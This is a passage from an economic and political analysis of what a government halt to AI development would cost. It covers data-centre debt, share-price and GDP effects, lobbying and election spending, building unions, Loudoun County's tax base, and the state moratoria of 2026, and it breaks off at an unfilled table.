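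Many of the predicted losses never occurred. When utilities sold their fossil-fuel plants in the late 1990s, buyers often paid more than book value because the plants had sites and grid connections that were hard to replace. Sellers would do worse after a shutdown of AI, because it would remove a large group of electricity customers, whereas Order 888 changed who supplied the electricity without reducing how much people used.

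The promise of cost recovery also helped win over utilities that stood to lose their monopolies. With their support, California's law passed the legislature unanimously in 1996. A government planning a shutdown could offer utilities similar terms, which would leave them little reason to fight it, but much of the cost would fall on people who had never had a contract with a data centre.

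## Debt, share prices and dependence on AI investment

If a halt stranded a power plant, the utility could recover much of the cost from its customers. Data centre owners and their lenders have no such right, and they have far more money at stake. Some economists fear that even an ordinary fall in AI spending would damage the wider economy. An opponent of a halt could go further and claim that the country could not withstand one.

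A halt could hurt the economy in four ways. Companies would cancel orders for buildings and equipment, and some borrowers would default. Shareholders would become poorer and spend less. Over time, the country would miss productivity gains from better AI. The size of each loss would depend on the kind of halt.

| Measure | Orders | Loans | Share prices | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction moratorium | Most new orders stop | Losses mainly on unfinished sites | Chipmakers probably fall most | Gains come more slowly |
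| Compute limit | Many orders stop | Losses depend on demand for inference | Chipmakers and hyperscalers fall | Gains from existing models only |
| Full shutdown | All orders stop | Heavy losses, unless a rich tenant guaranteed the debt | Largest fall | Existing services end too |

### What the buildout adds to GDP

Capital Economics expects hyperscaler spending to rise from about $800 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027, according to CBS News. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that the firm expects AI investment to fall in 2028. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* cites Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that investment in all American AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. Railway construction averaged about 2.2% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890, according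 to 许 in *史上最大投资潮*.

Estimates of how much American growth comes from this spending range from a fifth to nearly all of it. Imports explain part of the gap. To calculate GDP, statisticians add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports. When an American company buys a $100 server from Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $100, so GDP stays the same.

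Harvard economist Jason Furman found that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That figure includes imported servers. After subtracting technology imports, Carpinelli and colleagues put the share at about 20% over the first nine months of the year. When they instead counted the output of technology industries, including cloud services, the share was about 40% for the first half.

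People also confuse a sector's share of GDP with its share of growth. If GDP grows from 100 to 102 in a year while AI investment grows from 1.5 to 2, AI investment is about 2% of GDP but accounts for a quarter of growth. If AI investment stays at 2 the following year, it adds nothing to growth, although its share of GDP hardly changes.

This confusion probably explains why CBS News reports a Federal Reserve estimate that data centres, power facilities and related equipment made up roughly 20% of GDP over the preceding year. A fifth of American GDP would be more than $6 trillion, about eight times what the hyperscalers are spending. A fifth of GDP growth is much more plausible. It would match the Bank of Italy result and come close to Barclays' estimate, reported by Sky News Arabia, that AI investment accounts for about a quarter of the past year's growth. CBS News does not name a study. Its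 source may be a July note from the Federal Reserve (2026), but that note finds limited signs of broad change in national output so far.

Economists also disagree about what would have happened without the boom. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," Van Nieuwerburgh says in IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*. Furman thinks interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and that extra growth elsewhere might have made up about half of what AI added. The recession claim looks too strong for 2025, when most growth remained after subtracting imports.

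### Lost orders for buildings and equipment

A halt could end all AI investment, so the loss could exceed what that investment adds to growth in a good year. The $800 billion that hyperscalers are spending in 2026 equals about 2.5% of American GDP. Furman estimates that imports make up about 75% of data-centre investment, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*. So if all $800 billion stopped, GDP would fall by about 0.6% directly, and by somewhat more once builders and electricians who lost work cut their own spending. This calculation leaves out spending by smaller operators and utilities, but it includes some hyperscaler spending abroad.

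Capital Economics gets a similar result. Vicky Redwood, its chief economic adviser, estimates that a 10% yearly fall in AI spending from current levels would take around 0.1% off GDP growth. If the effect is proportional, a complete stop within a year would take off about 1%. Her colleague Neil Shearing puts the effect of a pullback at about 0.3 percentage points. He expects Taiwan and Korea, which supply much of the equipment, to suffer more than the United States.

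Import figures may hide part of what the United States would lose from a halt. Asian factories make Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia is a Californian company and keeps much of the price as profit. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may not record all of this income as American exports of services. A halt would also end any income that went unrecorded.

Stephen Brown, the firm's chief North America economist, expects a slowdown without a recession, partly because developers would finish the data centres they had already begun. That reasoning is reasonable if companies plan fewer new sites, but it would not apply to a shutdown or to a construction moratorium that covered half-built sites, either of which could stop work everywhere on the same day. A government could reduce the economic harm by letting companies finish the sites they had begun, although that would increase the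 number of chips in use.

Brown also notes that technology companies have done little hiring during the boom, so few of their jobs depend directly on it. Still, employment can recover much more slowly than GDP. Output fell only slightly in the 2001 recession, but the United States took four years to regain the jobs it lost, according to The National Memo's *Bursting The AI Bubble Just Might Be Better For (Almost) Everyone*. Furman fears that in the next recession companies will replace workers with AI and never rehire them. A halt to AI would remove that risk only if it also shut down existing models.

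### Falling share prices

Falling share prices could do more damage than lost construction. Shares make up about 35% of American households' net wealth, compared with 26% at the height of the internet boom in 2000, according to Sofokleous10's *What if the AI bubble bursts?* (2026). People who feel richer spend more, and Brown estimates that this wealth effect is adding roughly 0.5 percentage points to growth in 2026. If the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 20% of its value, he expects the effect to subtract 0.5 points instead, leaving growth one percentage point lower.

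These figures imply that household spending responds fairly weakly to losses in share wealth. If household wealth is about $180 trillion, shares account for $63 trillion of it, and a 20% fall in share prices would erase $12.6 trillion. A drag of 0.5% of GDP is about $160 billion, so households would cut their yearly spending by a little over one cent for each dollar lost.

Furman (2026), in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, expects falling share prices to have an even milder effect. He reports that households did not raise their spending much as share prices rose, so they would not have to cut it sharply if the market fell. Even so, he and Capital Economics roughly agree on how much the whole boom adds to growth. Furman estimates 0.6 to 0.7 points, using a model that covers rising share prices as well as construction. Capital Economics estimates about 0.8 points, with 0.3 from investment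 and 0.5 from the wealth effect.

A halt of several years might well cause a fall of about the size Brown considers. In McCluskey's model of a two-year pause, hyperscalers' shares fall by 34% and chipmakers' by 56%. If the affected companies made up 40% of the S&P 500 and their shares fell by 40% on average, the index would lose 16% even if no other shares fell.

Hyperscalers might do better in a halt than McCluskey expects, because they could save a great deal of cash by no longer buying chips and building data centres. On 14 September 2026, soon after the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace of AI development, Nvidia fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, writes that investors were separating companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. One day's trading is weak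 evidence about the effects of a compulsory halt.

Sky News Arabia reports that Furman does not think a 30% fall in share valuations and a complete stop to data-centre construction would by themselves cause a recession, mainly because of the high share of imports. The Capital Economics figures make this look less certain. Scaled proportionally, a 30% fall in shares would lower growth by about 1.25 percentage points, and a complete stop to AI investment would lower it by another point. Together, that is about as much as the American economy grows in a normal year, so growth would be close to zero, and another shock, such as large losses on loans, could turn it negative.

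### Who lent the money

Companies used to fund most of the buildout from their own earnings. Furman writes that capital spending by the five biggest AI spenders equalled about half of the cash their businesses generated in 2024, but 95% over the past four quarters. New borrowing covered about 9% of their capital spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026.

The wider industry had borrowed almost $850 billion in 2026 by October, about four times what the same companies borrowed in 2023, according to Enikos.gr's *Τα γιγαντιαία χρέη της βιομηχανίας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης προκαλούν εκνευρισμό στους επενδυτές*. The last row of the table is the total minus the other rows.

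| Borrower | Debt issued in 2026, in billions of dollars |
|---|---:|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | 214 |
| SoftBank and SpaceX | 91 |
| Chip industry | 84 |
| Special-purpose companies | 79 |
| Ten listed companies that rent out AI chips | 57 |
| Oracle | 25 |
| Other equipment suppliers and electric utilities | about 300 |

Meta's Hyperion campus is financed through a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold that project. The company borrowed $27 billion against assets worth about $30 billion, Xu reports, and it repays lenders from Meta's rent. Because Meta owns only a minority of its joint venture with Blue Owl, the debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. Meta may not have to record its guarantee there either.

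If the Hyperion campus lost 10% of its value, its owners would lose their entire $3 billion stake, and any further fall would leave the campus worth less than the debt. Expected income is about 1.15 times the debt payments, so it can fall by only 13% before the company has trouble paying.

Much of the money for data centres comes from private credit funds, which negotiate loans directly with borrowers. Pension funds, insurers and university endowments supply most of what these funds lend, according to Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts*. Some funds have also bought insurance companies and can fill the insurers' portfolios with these loans. Commercial banks lend to the funds, so a bank can lose money on AI even if it has never dealt with an AI company.

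A pension fund that owns technology shares, a stake in a private credit fund and bonds from an insurer may be less diversified than it seems. Chicago Booth warns that such investments may all depend on the same demand for AI. Many data centre projects also rely on the same few large tenants, according to Columbia Business School.

Even experts cannot easily tell who would bear the losses. 许 puts the debt in these structures at about $1.4 trillion and reports that banks hold roughly half of it. But Chicago Booth describes a stress test in which the first losses fall mostly outside regulated banks. Both could be true if banks mainly hold senior debt, which loses money only after other investors' stakes are gone. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues in *Data Centers* that the arrangements raise borrowing and hide risk while protecting the hyperscalers' credit ratings. A government preparing a halt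 would struggle to identify in advance which banks and insurers might need help.

### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, PREA Quarterly (2026) reported that bond sales had eased worries about data-centre loans falling due. Soon afterwards, the bonds became much harder to sell. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June but only $23 billion in September, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

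CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was among the first companies to suffer. It has $72 billion of liabilities and often leases buildings for 15 years or more, while its customers commit for shorter periods. The yield on one of its bonds rose from about 10% in July to 15% in October. Furman writes that by late November, insuring its debt against default cost about 12% of the insured amount per year.

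The price of insurance gives a rough estimate of how likely investors think a default is. If the insurance costs a share s of the debt each year, and lenders would recover a share R after a default, the chance of default within five years is

1 − e^(−5s/(1 − R))

On the usual assumption that lenders recover 40% of their money in a default, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implies a 63% chance that it will default. Insuring Oracle's debt costs about 3% a year, which implies a 22% chance. The true chances are probably lower, because the price of insurance also includes a reward to the seller for taking the risk.

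Tighter credit has added to other delays. SB Energy, a SoftBank company that needs $174 billion to fulfil its contracts, has postponed its initial public offering. At least 47 large American data-centre projects were delayed or refused, or lost their backers, in 2026, and Bernstein considers only about 35% of the planned capacity credible, according to Parekh. A president in 2029 may therefore inherit fewer data centres than companies have announced, and the hyperscalers, which can still borrow cheaply, will probably own a larger share of them.

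*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% after voters in the November elections backed limits on data centres. Later that month, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in one week, and a fund of chip companies' shares stood 42% below its summer peak, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust*. If consumers cut their yearly spending by one cent for each dollar lost, that week's losses would reduce it by about $40 billion, or 0.1% of GDP.

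### From $50 billion to $2 trillion in loan losses

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an immediate collapse of the market would cause about $50 billion of losses on data-centre loans, according to Flash.gr, citing the *WSJ*. Losses could reach $2 trillion if borrowing grows as fast as he expects and the boom collapses about two years from now, Sky News Arabia reports. That figure excludes losses on shares. Chicago Booth estimates losses of up to $140 billion in its own stress test and adds that they could grow as lending expands.

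If lenders lost half of what they were owed, they would need $4 trillion of outstanding loans to lose the estimated $2 trillion. The companies that borrowed the $850 billion owe a little over $3 trillion in total, including a lot of debt unrelated to AI. Losses of $2 trillion would therefore require lending to grow very quickly and most projects to go badly wrong. But the timing matters for a halt, because a collapse two years from now would come just before the next president takes office.

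Large losses do not always cause a financial crisis. When shares fall, their owners are poorer, but nobody has to repay anything. Asia Times (2025) notes that crises tend to involve bank debt, because a bank that loses money may stop lending to everyone else. Furman thinks AI losses are unlikely to spread as mortgage losses did in 2008. Many of the firms that held risky assets then had borrowed 30 to 40 times their own capital, often through overnight loans, so a fall of about 3% in the value of their assets could wipe out their capital. The funds that make a large share of private credit loans borrow about one dollar for each dollar of their own, and for longer periods.

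Furman also finds it reassuring that lenders are nervous. Investors in 2006 thought mortgage securities were safe, whereas buyers of CoreWeave's bonds demand a high return because they know they may not get their money back. But he expects any big problem in the AI boom to come from the financial system, and he thinks the risk, though small, is growing.

A shutdown would be a harder test than the market downturn Furman considers. Suppose a fund bought all the Hyperion bonds, half with its own money and half with a bank loan, and Meta pays nothing under its guarantee. If the campus lost 40% of its value, the bonds would lose a third of theirs and the fund's investors would lose two thirds of their money. The bank would lose money only if the campus lost more than 55% of its value. In an ordinary downturn, a new tenant paying a lower rent would probably keep the loss below that, but after a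 shutdown both the fund's investors and the bank would depend on Meta's guarantee.

Meta could probably honour such a guarantee, but a company that only rents out chips could not. A compute limit that left inference running would be closer to the downturn Furman has in mind. His argument is therefore good evidence that the financial system could survive a compute limit, at least at present levels of debt, but much weaker evidence that it could survive a shutdown in 2029.

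### Lost productivity

The productivity the country might forgo is potentially the largest loss and by far the least certain. Wachter and Wachter use investment data and stock market value to infer what investors seem to expect from AI. In their scenarios, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. In a $32 trillion economy, that is between $1.6 trillion and $18.6 trillion a year. Even the low figure is several times what the country would lose from cancelled construction.

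Those scenarios describe beliefs that would justify the investment, and investors have been wrong before. The Federal Reserve has found limited effects on national output so far, which gives some reason to doubt those beliefs. But the IMF (2026) argues that GDP figures overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting huge capital spending, and understate its broader effect by missing productivity gains elsewhere in the economy.

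A halt to development would preserve some of these gains. Companies are still learning to use the models they have, and Carpinelli and colleagues expect the deeper effects to arrive slowly as firms reorganise their work. Under a compute limit, firms could continue this learning and reorganisation. The country would lose what better models could have added, but it would lose productivity it already has only if existing models were shut down.

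The political effect of a halt may also be smaller than the economic one, because a worker notices a lost job at once, but few people will miss a pay rise they might have had in 2032. Investors are an exception, because share prices already reflect their hopes for future models. Adding the fall in share prices to the lost output would therefore count some of the same future income twice.

### If the market falls before a halt

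A market bust and a halt both reduce investment and share prices. In a bust, the owners lose money because customers won't pay enough, and new owners can buy the chips cheaply and keep them running. In a halt, the law forbids some or all of the service, even though customers may want it as much as ever. The owners lose income they would otherwise have earned, and they know which politicians were responsible.

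If AI investment collapsed in 2027 or 2028, a later government halt would destroy less value, because existing campuses would earn less and companies would buy fewer new chips. A halt would also do less harm to construction workers and suppliers, because most would already have lost their data-centre work.

Less money for training would also slow the development of more capable AI, so a government might see less need for a halt. A bust could therefore reduce both the added political cost D and the benefit B defined in the first section. If B fell by more than D, a halt would become less likely.

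A recession could also make politicians afraid to do anything that might eliminate more jobs. Opponents of a halt could argue that AI is the country's best hope of recovery, and voters might blame the halt for losses that the bust caused.

After a bust, the AI industry and its lenders would probably ask the government for help. Truthout's *As the AI Bubble Threatens to Burst* already urges people to oppose a bailout. Federal guarantees, or government shares in failing companies, would give taxpayers a direct interest in AI revenue. A bailout could therefore restore some of the resistance to halting AI that the bust had removed.

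The economist Paul Krugman expects no fiscal response to a bust in the next two years, because the White House and Congress would not agree on one, while Furman suggests that Trump might want to sign stimulus cheques, IBTimes UK reports. The government also has less room for a large rescue programme than it had shortly before the 2008 crisis, because federal debt held by the public has risen from about 35% of GDP to more than 100%.

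Krugman argues in *Warning* that the Federal Reserve could not easily save the industry by cutting interest rates. Lower rates add the most value to assets that will earn money far into the future, and he doubts that today's data centres will be worth much in ten years. If investors discounted future income at 8% instead of 10%, a power line with 30 years of steady earnings would gain 19% in value, but chips with six years of earnings would gain only 6%.

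The government could respond to a crash in AI investment without preserving the companies. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, proposes that Congress turn stranded data centres into a public cloud and pay for AI research that serves public purposes. It also recommends that Congress restrict risky financing and that the government prosecute fraud. If the government owned the chips, it could stop large training runs on them without fighting a private owner or paying compensation. But universities and agencies that had come to rely on the public cloud might resist a shutdown, and the research money could fund more capable models.

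The prospect of a halt can also help to cause a bust. In late November Nvidia's shares fell 8.9% in a day, and a strategist at Russell Investments said investors increasingly expected closer oversight of AI, according to Flash.gr. If share prices fall each time a halt looks more likely, shareholders will have less to lose by the time a law passes. But the politicians who proposed it may take the blame for the fall before the law has stopped any training runs.

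## Who would defend the buildout and who opposes it

Premise 3, that those who would lose can turn the loss into political resistance, depends on who bears the loss as well as on its size. Most shareholders who fear a halt would sooner sell their shares, which takes a minute, than write to a senator, but a county that pays its teachers out of data-centre taxes has no similarly easy way to avoid the loss.

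### Why small groups organise more easily

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. A policy that helps a group helps every member, including those who did nothing to win it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. If a campaign costs c and would bring the whole group a gain of V, a member who receives a share f of that gain will pay for the campaign alone only if

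f × V > c

Suppose a $100 million campaign would lower the chance of a permanent shutdown by one percentage point. The owner of the example campus has $28.2 billion to lose after three years of operation, so the campaign is worth $282 million to the owner, who would pay for all of it. Now suppose a shutdown would be worth $1,000 to each of 130 million households because it would make a catastrophe less likely. A $100 million campaign that raised the chance of a shutdown by one percentage point would be worth $1.3 billion to them together but only $10 to each, so no household would pay for it alone.

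Large groups can still organise if their members have another reason to join. Workers join a union for wages and access to jobs, and the union can then use its staff and dues to lobby. Olson called such lobbying a by-product.

The groups with money in the buildout would not all fight the same measure:

| Group | What it would lose | How long the stake lasts | Measure it has most reason to fight |
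|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | Growth from better models | As long as they expect to improve them | Compute limit or research ban |
| Chip makers | New orders | Renewed with each generation of chips | Any measure that stops purchases |
| Data-centre owners | Quasi-rent | About 6 years for chips, 20 for buildings | Full shutdown |
| Lenders | Repayment | The life of the loan | Full shutdown |
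| Utilities | Unrecovered cost of plants and lines | 30 years or more | Full shutdown |
| Building unions | Work on the next site | A year or two per site | Construction moratorium |
| Landowners | The price of an unsold site | Until the sale | Construction moratorium |
| Counties | Yearly taxes, mostly on chips | As long as owners replace the chips | Any measure that stops replacement |

### The companies and their money

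Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Their filings show $2.15 million, $2.11 million and $1.53 million, a total of $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts the total at $7.5 million, and the companies use different accounting methods, so the figures are not exactly comparable. At the rate in the filings, the three would spend about $23 million a year on lobbying, which a break-even one-gigawatt campus earns above its running costs in about a day.

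The growth in lobbying spending is recent. Nvidia spent $640,000 in all of 2024 and $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI almost doubled its spending in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic almost tripled its spending, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Older technology companies have spent at this level for years. Microsoft has reported at least $2 million every quarter since 2021 and Google regularly reports more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

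Not all of this money goes to resisting regulation. Anthropic's filing lists child safety, export controls on chips and a bill to make data centres pay for their electricity. OpenAI's filing lists security tests for its strongest models and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. A company's lobbying total therefore indicates how much access it could use to oppose a halt, but not whether it would oppose one.

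Election spending is larger and more openly divided. Leading the Future, a political network that wants light federal rules, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). A rival network, Public First, wants stricter oversight. Its arm Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

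Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterm elections and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Leading the Future's best-known success was in a New York primary, where it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law. Public First had spent $15 million to support him.

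The donors did not always get what they paid for. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Brockman dropped a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's own employees objected. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, who lost the election. It also reports that both AI networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in the general election.

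AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out in a statement carried by NDTV Profit, so the industry needs only 41 senators to block a halt there. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI money. He may be right about a vote that the public is watching, but lobbyists usually have more influence over definitions and exemptions, and an exemption for inference could be worth billions to a data-centre owner.

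### Lenders, utilities and landowners

Chip makers depend on new orders, so a measure that leaves every existing data centre running could still severely cut their sales that year. Lenders are exposed to losses for much longer. The bonds behind Meta's Hyperion campus fall due in 2049, by which time the owner will have replaced the chips several times. The savers whose money is in such bonds are one of the large groups that Olson described as silent, but a few fund managers act for them.

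One such manager, Blackstone, owns the data-centre operator QTS, and in September 2026 the two joined OpenAI, SoftBank and several building unions in the American Infrastructure Alliance. The alliance hopes to agree standards with state and local officials and, in return, avoid construction moratoria. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, reports that it will begin in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina, and is looking ahead to state legislatures in 2027 and the presidential campaign of 2028. Other lenders seem to have protected themselves by charging higher interest, as CoreWeave's bondholders did, and lenders who can sell or reprice their loans have less need to lobby.

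Utilities have the longest-term stakes in the buildout and long-standing connections in state capitals. Dominion has for years been among the largest corporate donors in Virginia politics, and the state's legislators elect the commissioners who set Dominion's prices. But a promise that utilities would recover their costs, like the one California made in the 1990s, could make their opposition to a halt cheaper to end than that of data-centre owners.

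Landowners can make a fortune from one sale and have no further stake once the developer has paid. In Prince William County, Virginia, owners of farms and houses near the Manassas battlefield asked the county to rezone about 2,100 acres for data centres. The supervisors approved the rezoning in December 2023, but neighbours sued and a judge voided it in August 2025. Owners who have signed an option but not yet sold have the most to lose from a moratorium. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) warns them that a project's place in the queue for electricity does not guarantee that anyone will build it.

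### Building unions and the jobs they defend

JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, estimated in 2024 that a typical large data centre needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 once it is open. *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) reports that JLARC also credits the industry with 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion a year in GDP for the state. Most of that benefit comes from construction, so the total would fall if companies stopped building, even if every existing data centre stayed open.

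Some unions rely on data centres for much of their work. Members of a Washington-area local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) worked 14 million hours a year a decade ago and will probably exceed 33 million in 2026, one of its leaders writes in The Iola Register's *Why electricians love data centers. And you should, too*. The 2026 figure equals about 16,500 full-time jobs. The local told the Associated Press that data centres account for at least half of its members' hours. Experienced electricians earn $62 an hour plus $30 in benefits, so up to $1.5 billion a year in members' pay and benefits could depend on data centres, though apprentices earn less. In central Ohio, data centres account for at least 40% of hours, according to AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026).

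Unions have acted on that interest in several states. They worked against a moratorium in Maine, the ending of a tax exemption in Virginia, and proposed standards in Illinois that would have made data centres supply their own energy. A steamfitters' local that covers Virginia, Maryland and Washington has warned candidates not to expect its endorsement if they oppose new data centres, and a Kansas union endorsed a Republican for governor mainly over the issue. Townhall's *Even Unions Are Recognizing That AI Data Centers Are America's Future* (2026), a conservative commentary, takes these last two examples from *The Wall Street Journal*.

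Unions are useful allies for technology companies because they can fill a council meeting with local people and many Democrats depend on their support. Katie Muth, a Pennsylvania state senator, told the AP that she struggled to win fellow Democrats' support for her data-centre bill when unions backed a weaker one. Technology companies also spend tens of millions of dollars on training programmes, some of them with the unions, so the unions could lose that money as well as jobs if the buildout stopped.

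Labour as a whole is divided. The Huron Valley Area Labor Federation, which represents over 22,000 workers in Michigan, called for a moratorium on large data centres in July. WEMU's *Huron Valley Area Labor Federation calls for data center moratorium* (2026) quotes its president, Ian Robinson, as saying that most members work in other industries and get nothing from the construction but "sure as hell pay the cost". Contractors estimate that about a third of workers on data-centre projects belong to unions, although the plumbers' and pipefitters' union believes it has members on more than 90% of sites.

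Building workers want to protect future work, not sunk capital. A compute limit would hurt them only to the extent that it led companies to cancel projects, whereas a construction moratorium would stop their work immediately. Their skills also transfer, since an electrician can wire a hospital or a power station. A government could therefore reduce building unions' opposition by paying for enough other construction, without compensating data-centre owners.

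### A county and a state with something to lose

Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the densest concentrations of data centres in the world, and by the mid-2020s they supplied about a third of the county government's revenue. The money has helped supervisors repeatedly cut the tax rate on homes. Without it, the county would have to collect about 50% more from everyone else to maintain its revenue.

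Most of the money comes from a yearly tax on the equipment inside the buildings. Suppose a county taxes computing equipment at 4% of its assessed value, which starts at 50% of the purchase price and falls by 10 percentage points a year until it reaches 10%. Loudoun's terms are roughly similar. The owner of the example campus, with $28 billion of equipment, would pay $560 million in the first year but only $112 million in the fifth, so the county's revenue would fall unless the owner kept buying chips.

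A compute limit could hurt such a county nearly as much as a shutdown, though more slowly. If rental prices fell too far to justify new chips, the owner would run the old ones until they wore out. The campus would stay open, but the county would lose four fifths of the equipment tax. An exemption for inference therefore protects AI users better than it protects the county's budget.

Loudoun depends on data centres but does not welcome every proposal. In March 2025 its supervisors ended automatic approval for new data centres, so each one now needs a public hearing and a vote. Residents who want fewer new data centres may still object to closing existing ones.

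Virginia's state government depends on the industry in a different way, because it gives up revenue to attract data centres. It exempts servers and software from a 5.3% sales tax until 2035. The exemption once cost about $1.4 million a year and now costs an estimated $1.9 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026).

In 2026 Virginia's Senate proposed ending the exemption eight years early. The House of Delegates and Governor Abigail Spanberger wanted to keep existing agreements intact, according to WTOP News' *Virginia General Assembly approves budget days before potential partial government shutdown* (2026). In June, days before the state's spending authority ran out, the two chambers agreed to keep the exemption and tax data centres 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour they use.

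For the example campus, the exemption saves the owner nearly $1.5 billion on each set of chips. Under the earlier assumptions about electricity use, the new tax would cost about $78 million a year, or $470 million over the chips' six-year life, leaving the owner about $1 billion ahead.

The industry still objected to the deal. Josh Levi, who heads the Data Center Coalition, said the legislature was "breaking its commitments" to companies that had invested hundreds of billions of dollars, according to WSLS's *Virginia lawmakers pass budget despite data center controversies* (2026). This combines the sunk-cost argument with a warning that future investors would go elsewhere. The argument helped save a tax break with nine years left to run, but did not stop legislators from imposing a new charge.

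A halt would do less direct damage to Virginia's budget than to Loudoun's. The state keeps at most $600 million a year from the electricity tax, about 1.6% of its annual budget, and refunds anything above that. It would not recover the $1.9 billion in tax it forgoes, because few companies would be buying servers after a halt. It is more exposed through wages, and through counties that would ask it to replace their lost revenue.

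### Local opposition

The few hundred households around a proposed data centre are also a small group with a lot at stake, so Olson's argument implies that they will organise too, and they have. Gallup (2026) telephoned a random sample of 1,000 American adults between 2 and 18 March and asked whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI technology. It found that 71% were opposed and 27% were in favour, with a margin of error of four points. Those strongly opposed made up 48% of all respondents. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area.

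Opposition has since grown on at least one measure. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adult citizens in June and July and found that 61% opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in the spring. The lower figure does not contradict Gallup's, because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, and a quarter did. A later national poll put opposition at 69%, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

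Opponents have stopped some projects. In September 2025 Google withdrew a plan for a data centre on 468 acres in Indianapolis just before the city council was due to vote. But a council's refusal does not always end a project. Tucson's council unanimously rejected a large campus called Project Blue in August 2025, but the developer continued with it outside the city limits. Unions have since negotiated a labour agreement for it.

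Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reports that by August 2026 at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centre construction. In November, 43 cities voted for restrictions. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* notes that developers have challenged local pauses in court and that several places have withdrawn or replaced theirs.

### The state moratoria

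Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counts 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centres.

New York became the first state to impose a data centre moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on 14 July. The order covers data centres that use 50 megawatts or more and lasts for up to a year, or until the state finishes new environmental standards. During that time, the state's environmental department will issue discretionary permits only for applications it had already judged complete, according to *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (Reuters, 2026). The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts and permanent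 rules on electricity prices and efficiency. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill was on its way to Hochul at the start of December.

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott paused data-centre approvals in Texas by telling the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data-centre project waiting for a connection before letting any more proceed. Data centres accounted for about 90% of the 474 gigawatts of new connection requests. Projects in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's area, and those that generate all their own power, were probably exempt. About 300 large data centres faced delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

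In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*. The environmental regulator resumed its reviews after ERCOT told it that the audit was complete, and soon approved an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* does not report that grid approvals have also resumed, and ERCOT has not published its findings. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium as soon as she takes office in January.

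If existing data centres create their own defenders, restrictions should be harder to pass in states with more data centres. The table uses figures that Getlen takes from the research firm Cleanview.

| State | Operating capacity, megawatts | Planned capacity, megawatts | Action by the state in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---|
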